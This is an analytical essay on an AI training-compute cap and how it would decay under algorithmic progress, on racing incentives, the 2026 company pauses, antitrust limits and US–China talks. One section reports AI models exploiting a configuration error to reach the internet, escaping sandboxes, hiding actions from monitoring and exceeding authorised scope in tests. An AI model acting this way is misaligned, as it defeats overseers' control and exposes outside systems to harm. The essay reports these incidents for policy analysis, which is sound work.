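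The treaty would also forbid research into more efficient ways to train general AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Most applied research could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Scher and colleagues also want countries to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. But they concede that a few researchers working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

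Countries would respond to violations with sanctions first and, as a last resort, could sabotage or bomb a data centre. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

One weakness is that the council must unanimously approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would still have satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and would probably find a veto suspicious, but it might not learn enough to justify sanctions.

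### Why a fixed cap permits more each year

Better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding the cap. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in *t* years will match a run of 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ operations with today's methods. Suppose the best existing model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the cap. A developer who obeys the cap can match that model when *g*ᵗ = 500, so

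*t* = ln 500 / ln *g*.

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, a common estimate for pretraining, the gap closes in about 5.7 years. At sixfold a year, which Ho and colleagues inferred from benchmark scores, it closes in 3.5 years. At 16-fold a year, MIRI's median estimate for catch-up, it closes in 2.2 years.

The catch-up rate may be the most relevant at first, because the larger model would still exist under the draft treaty and other developers could learn from its outputs. After they matched it, they would have no stronger model to learn from, so the slower rates would probably be a better guide.

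Limits on cluster size would weaken in the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, inspectors have to monitor clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capabilities. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below two after two years and below one after three.

### Whether a cap would also slow algorithms

The calculation assumes that algorithms would improve as fast under a cap as they do now. They might not, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence and conclude that progress in AI should slow in proportion to growth in compute. They reason as follows:

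1. A model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, depends on *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve according to the equation that Erdil and his co-authors used, but with *E*, the compute researchers use for experiments, as the only research effort.
3. If *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at that rate multiplied by λ/β, the return to research.
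4. If *C* and *E* grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute.

Under this model, if compute grew half as fast, a time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, time horizons rose almost linearly with training compute, at similar slopes in both families (R² = 0.91), but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The fit improved to 0.95 after they adjusted for models whose compute wasn't split optimally between size and data. They consider this limited support, and other theories would predict the same pattern.

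They also applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028 even though nobody imposes a limit. With that slowdown, the model projects that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

The weak point is the assumption that only compute limits research, which rules out AI researchers continuing to find better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. If labour matters too, progress with compute frozen would depend on how quickly the number and ability of researchers, human or artificial, grew.

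Freezing research effort altogether could have a very large effect. If algorithms then became only about 6.5 times as efficient in five years, as they would with a return to research of 1, the cap would permit the equivalent of 6.5 × 10²⁴ of today's operations, far short of 5 × 10²⁶. But one good idea could make that figure too low. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute developers needed by a factor of about seven.

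But a cap on the size of each run wouldn't stop research. A company with 200,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 84 minutes, so it could do 17 a day. Researchers could test every promising idea at the largest permitted size instead of relying on smaller models, so they might improve models of that size faster than they do now. Governments could prevent this only by also restricting experiments, as the draft treaty would. These restrictions are the most intrusive part of the treaty, but without them the cap might not stay effective for long.

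Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute at larger scale, which is another reason to expect slower progress under a cap. Developers would keep the savings already available at 10²⁴ operations but couldn't increase them by building larger models. If half of the threefold yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, depends on growing scale, the remaining gain is √3, or about 1.7 times a year, and the 500-fold gap takes 11 years to close instead of 5.7. Researchers might partly make up for this by looking for methods suited to a fixed size.

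### How far governments could lower the cap

Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would test models trained below the cap to learn how capable they had become. Its director could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Since each member has a veto, the United States and China would have to agree on every lasting reduction.

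The cap on computing would also soon have to be very low. If efficiency tripled each year, governments would have to cut the cap to a third of its previous level each year to keep the permitted capability constant. After a little over three years, the cap would equal the amount of computing one H100 chip can do in a year. If efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, the cap would reach that level in less than two years.

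As the cap fell, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues aren't sure anyone could do this and think it would be wrong even if they could. Sastry and colleagues also want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. Lowering the cap could therefore offset a few years of algorithmic progress, but not decades.

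### Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help both small developers and large ones. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify images in ImageNet with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets a developer reach a higher level on the same budget, which helps the largest developers go further.

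Suppose one developer uses 100 times as much compute as another, and efficiency triples each year for both. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's current level in about 4.2 years, but by then the larger one's effective compute has also grown 100-fold, so it is still 100 times ahead. Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the largest developers' models and spread later. In the meantime, governments can learn about the danger and the largest developers can use their better models for defence.

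This warning period depends on large developers being free to use more compute than small ones. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders lose their advantage when performance reaches a natural ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits. A legal cap could have a similar effect, because it would hold the richest developers to the same 10²⁴ operations as everyone else. A run of that size costs about $560,000, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour. If better algorithms eventually made such a run dangerous, thousands of organisations might be able to afford one at about the same time.

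Pilz and colleagues' reasoning is therefore a strong argument against relying on a fixed cap alone. It also supports the draft treaty's plan to monitor and test models well below the cap. Supporters of a cap could add that, without one, the first dangerous model would come sooner. If that model escaped control, its developer's head start of a few years would provide no protection.

### Ways around a cap

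Developers can make up for less training by using more compute when they run a model. They can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and choose the best. The draft treaty mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues accept that limits on use would have to be more invasive. They argue that governments should therefore act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run.

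In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. METR has since found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which makes that judgement harder to defend. A treaty signed now might have to restrict what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones.

Reinforcement learning also makes inspection harder. The draft treaty counts it as training, but much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions. An inspector who relied on network traffic to tell training from ordinary use might mistake reinforcement learning for ordinary use.

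A group could also spread a training run over many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about a week, though slow connections between sites would lengthen the run. The draft treaty would treat chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the sites were working together.

A government might also keep a secret data centre. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could exceed the cap in 12 days, but it would need 16 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after five years the site could train an equally capable model in 24 days. A breach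 that hardly matters when a treaty begins could therefore become serious later.

Inspectors also lack mature tools. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of verification as "nascent" and say it isn't yet clear what is technically possible. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring devices for chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, governments would have to rely on inspectors inside data centres or switch chips off.

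### How much time a cap could buy

The useful measure of a cap is how long it delays advanced AI. Suppose advanced AI needs 100 times the effective compute of the model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Without a cap, developers improve their algorithms and also increase their training compute fivefold each year. Under the cap, better algorithms alone have to supply a 50,000-fold gain.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years to advanced AI without a cap | Years with the cap | Approximate delay |
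|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 1.1 | 3.9 | 3 years |
| 6 times | 1.4 | 6.0 | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 | 9.8 | 8 years |
| 3 times, but 16 times under the cap until developers match the existing model | 1.7 | 6.4 | 5 years |
| 3 times, but 1.7 times under the cap | 1.7 | 19.7 | 18 years |

The hundredfold requirement is made up, so the delays are more informative than the dates. If a cap on computing power doesn't limit research, a delay of about five years seems the most reasonable guess, because developers could copy existing models at first but would then have nobody to follow. A delay of 18 years requires algorithms to improve much more slowly under the cap, which is plausible only if governments also restrict experiments. Even the shortest delay is longer than the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety research.

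These figures assume that everyone obeys the cap and that nobody reaches advanced AI by improving an existing model. If developers could do that with 10²³ operations of further training, the cap on new models would not delay advanced AI. Secret projects could also shorten the delay. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s and access to the latest methods could reach the hundredfold target in about 5.6 years, compared with 9.8 years for developers who obeyed the cap. The cap would then delay advanced AI by about four years instead of eight, and whoever ran the hidden site would have it first.

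## Whether companies and governments will accept limits

A government that can enforce a limit may still refuse to impose it. American officials could count the chips in American data centres and forbid training runs above a certain size, but President Trump opposes slowing AI down. Companies have accepted delays, but outsiders have almost no way to check them. Better inspection would help outsiders check those delays, but it wouldn't remove Trump's opposition.

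### When developers would rather hold back

Suppose two equally capable developers each choose whether to work carefully or hurry. Each values building advanced AI first at 100, coming second at 30 and a catastrophe at 0. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, which is worth 65 on average if there is no catastrophe. A developer that hurries always beats a careful one, but only hurried work risks causing a catastrophe.

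| Chance that hurried AI causes a catastrophe | Developer's choice | Value if the rival is careful | Value if the rival hurries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Careful | 65 | 27 |
| 10% | Hurry | 90 | 58.5 |
| 50% | Careful | 65 | 15 |
| 50% | Hurry | 50 | 32.5 |

At 10%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 58.5, although both would get 65 if they were both careful. A promise to be careful won't help, because each gains by breaking it. A penalty for hurrying would have to exceed 31.5 to make care the better choice in every case.

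At a 50% risk, a developer does better by being careful than by hurrying if its rival is careful too. The developers now have a coordination problem, in which each hurries only if it expects the other to. A developer that is at least 54% sure its rival will be careful should be careful as well, even without penalties. At a 40% risk, it would need to be 81% sure. Below 35%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and a developer does better by hurrying even if it is certain its rival will be careful.

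Grace's objection to the arms-race picture, that nobody wins by building an AI they can't control, is therefore most convincing to people who think the risk is high. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) writes that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at about 15–25%. With the invented values in the table, someone who applied that estimate to hurried AI would want a binding rule for everyone but wouldn't hold back alone, which is similar to Amodei's position. The commenter adds that if Anthropic had an 80% chance of building AI safely in a hurry and its rivals had a 60% chance, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

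### How rivalry and information affect precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to one another.

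If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, we can work out how careful *n* teams will be:

1. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by about δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so it gains *es*δ/μ.
2. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so it loses δ/*n*.
3. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*ne*), or at full precaution if that number is above 1.

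With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose *s* = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. But if two teams think a rival's safe AI is half as good as their own (*e* = 0.5), both take full precautions and there is no disaster. Reducing hostility between teams can therefore lower the risk as much as reducing the number of teams.

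More surprisingly, the teams take more risk when they know one another's capabilities. A leader ahead by Δ can then take a precaution of at most Δ/*e*, because a rival would cut its own precautions to overtake a more careful leader. With two teams and *e* = 1, the lead averages a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%.

This is a reason to be cautious about plans to publish measurements of progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI will publish the perplexity of its models over time despite the competitive sensitivity. Rivals would learn how far ahead OpenAI is, and that kind of information raises the risk in the model above. But that model leaves out agreements. Companies that can verify one another's precautions as well as their capabilities could make the kind of deal that works in the 50% case above.

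### The pauses and delays of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change showed that a company could abandon a promise to stop alone once rivals were close, though it didn't stop or restart any work. Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model from February to June. The blog Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

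The main pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face in July.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What continued | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to deploy | Two weeks | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | Only OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests using AI agents | Outside reviewers had not verified its security fixes |
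| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Beyond the planned date in October | Access to GPT-6 Astra | Whether the model was on sale |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales of current models | A statement in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Sales of current models | Whether new models were on sale |
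| Anthropic, from November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Safety and security research with the new model | Nothing yet |

Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work in August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks.

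OpenAI paused training again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed training on 1 October.

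OpenAI alone decided when its systems were safe enough to resume training. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

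OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A company can decide that one model isn't ready without accepting limits on later ones.

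Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident had forced it. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve model weight security and alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to projects such as alignment. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Those changes may improve safety more than the six-week delay itself, though the number of issues is weak evidence of how serious they were.

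Anthropic made a separate decision to pause new releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

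Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic didn't lead Google to stop releasing models. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. The same account quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. None of this proves that Google sped up because others had paused.

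### Whether the delays were real

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough and which research counts as safety work under the 14-day rule. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a sham.

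The best evidence of an actual delay is Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes the delay happened. But the filing doesn't show how much later the next model will arrive, because researchers could use the time to improve their methods and the chips could do other work.

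Outsiders couldn't confirm a six-week delay by testing models. The frontier has recently advanced about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 1.7 points in six weeks, and a single model's score can be off by two or three points. Even at twice that pace, the delay would be hard to distinguish from measurement error.

An evaluator inside the company could do better by recording the planned start date in advance and then checking how the chips are used. Johnson reports that Anthropic has embedded METR, SecureBio and Accenture with employee-like access. Mowshowitz thinks companies have not fully delivered such access, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that required risk reports and audits would constrain a company determined to game them. Evaluators' access would be much more useful if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

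OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds have a similar weakness. According to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company calculates its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A shared limit would need a test that outsiders could run.

Release delays are easier for outsiders to check than development delays, because customers can see whether a new model is on sale. But they do less to slow frontier AI, because companies can keep working on the model's successor.

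### What the delays cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its nearest rival kept working at the same speed, a complete six-week stop would use up half the lead, and a second would use up the rest. The real loss is probably smaller because pretraining is only part of the company's work, but a company can't repeat even a small delay indefinitely while its rivals continue.

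Investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. It also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A company with new products to sell can delay a training run more easily than one that needs revenue from its next model.

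OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, but it has not said by how much. It soon resumed training, and in late November it was still calling for the industry to accept limits. These episodes are good evidence that leading companies can delay work by weeks and survive commercially, but weak evidence about a halt of several years, when investors would have to keep paying for chips that developers couldn't use for frontier training.

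Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's call for limits on the same day. Agreement is more plausible when two rivals ask for rules at once, but neither company stopped in exchange for a promise from the other. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Companies need that assurance to coordinate, and separate announcements don't provide it.

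### Why rivals can't simply agree to stop

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that a consensus may be hard to reach. Even willing companies would face a legal problem. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised one another not to train larger models for six months, a court might treat that promise as such an agreement.

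A safety motive might not protect AI companies that agree to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because the dangers are much larger, but they would be taking a considerable risk, since companies that break the law can face criminal fines and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

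Agreements on how to test models are legally safer, because courts generally weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. A shared test for whether a model hides its actions would be easier to defend than an agreement not to train before a set date. Each company can also delay on its own, as Anthropic did.

Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree privately to slow down, but it doesn't prevent a joint slowdown that the government supports. Companies can legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. The Defense Production Act also lets the president authorise voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and it protects companies that follow them from antitrust claims. Nobody has tested whether such an agreement could cover a pause in AI training.

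### What the American government will accept

On 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The same day, he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

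The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Auditors could still be useful if they let each company learn whether the others were taking the agreed precautions. That might be enough to sustain cooperation in the 50% case in the table, but it would not be enough in the 10% case, because a company would gain by hurrying even if it knew its rivals were being careful.

Congress may be more willing to act. Johnson writes that voters' anger about AI and data centres helped define the midterm elections in November, in which Democrats won the House of Representatives. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority. But a bill would also have to pass the Senate, and then either Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of both chambers would have to vote to override his veto. Before 2029, the new House majority is more likely to lead to hearings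 and draft laws than to a binding speed limit.

The companies may also support weaker limits in private than in public. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill, previously reported by Politico, that Anthropic promoted to Congress in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. In November, Amodei asked for stronger federal powers and wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas.

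Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have offered Congress what it thought could pass. Tech Trenches takes the less generous view that the private draft better reflects what the company wants. Lawmakers can test this by putting the November proposals into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic still supports it when competitors demand exceptions.

### What the United States and China have agreed

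Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to start an official dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two sides were due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' descriptions, which are almost identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". In both descriptions, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits but don't promise to limit anything.

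Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Speaking before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

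China's government has accepted talks, but neither it nor the American government has accepted Amodei's speed limit. His claim that authoritarian countries would continue whatever the democracies did is untested, because no American government has offered China a mutual limit. The claim would be much stronger if China refused such an offer despite workable inspections.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an escaped AI agent attacked Chinese computers and Beijing suspected the American military. It can't show either government that the other has stopped training. Shared tests might matter more in the long run. If they convinced both governments that rushing AI development was very dangerous, each would have its own reason to want a limit, and inspectors would only have to reassure each that the other was complying. If the tests suggested that the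 danger was modest, each government would still be tempted to race, and an agreement would need penalties that both feared.
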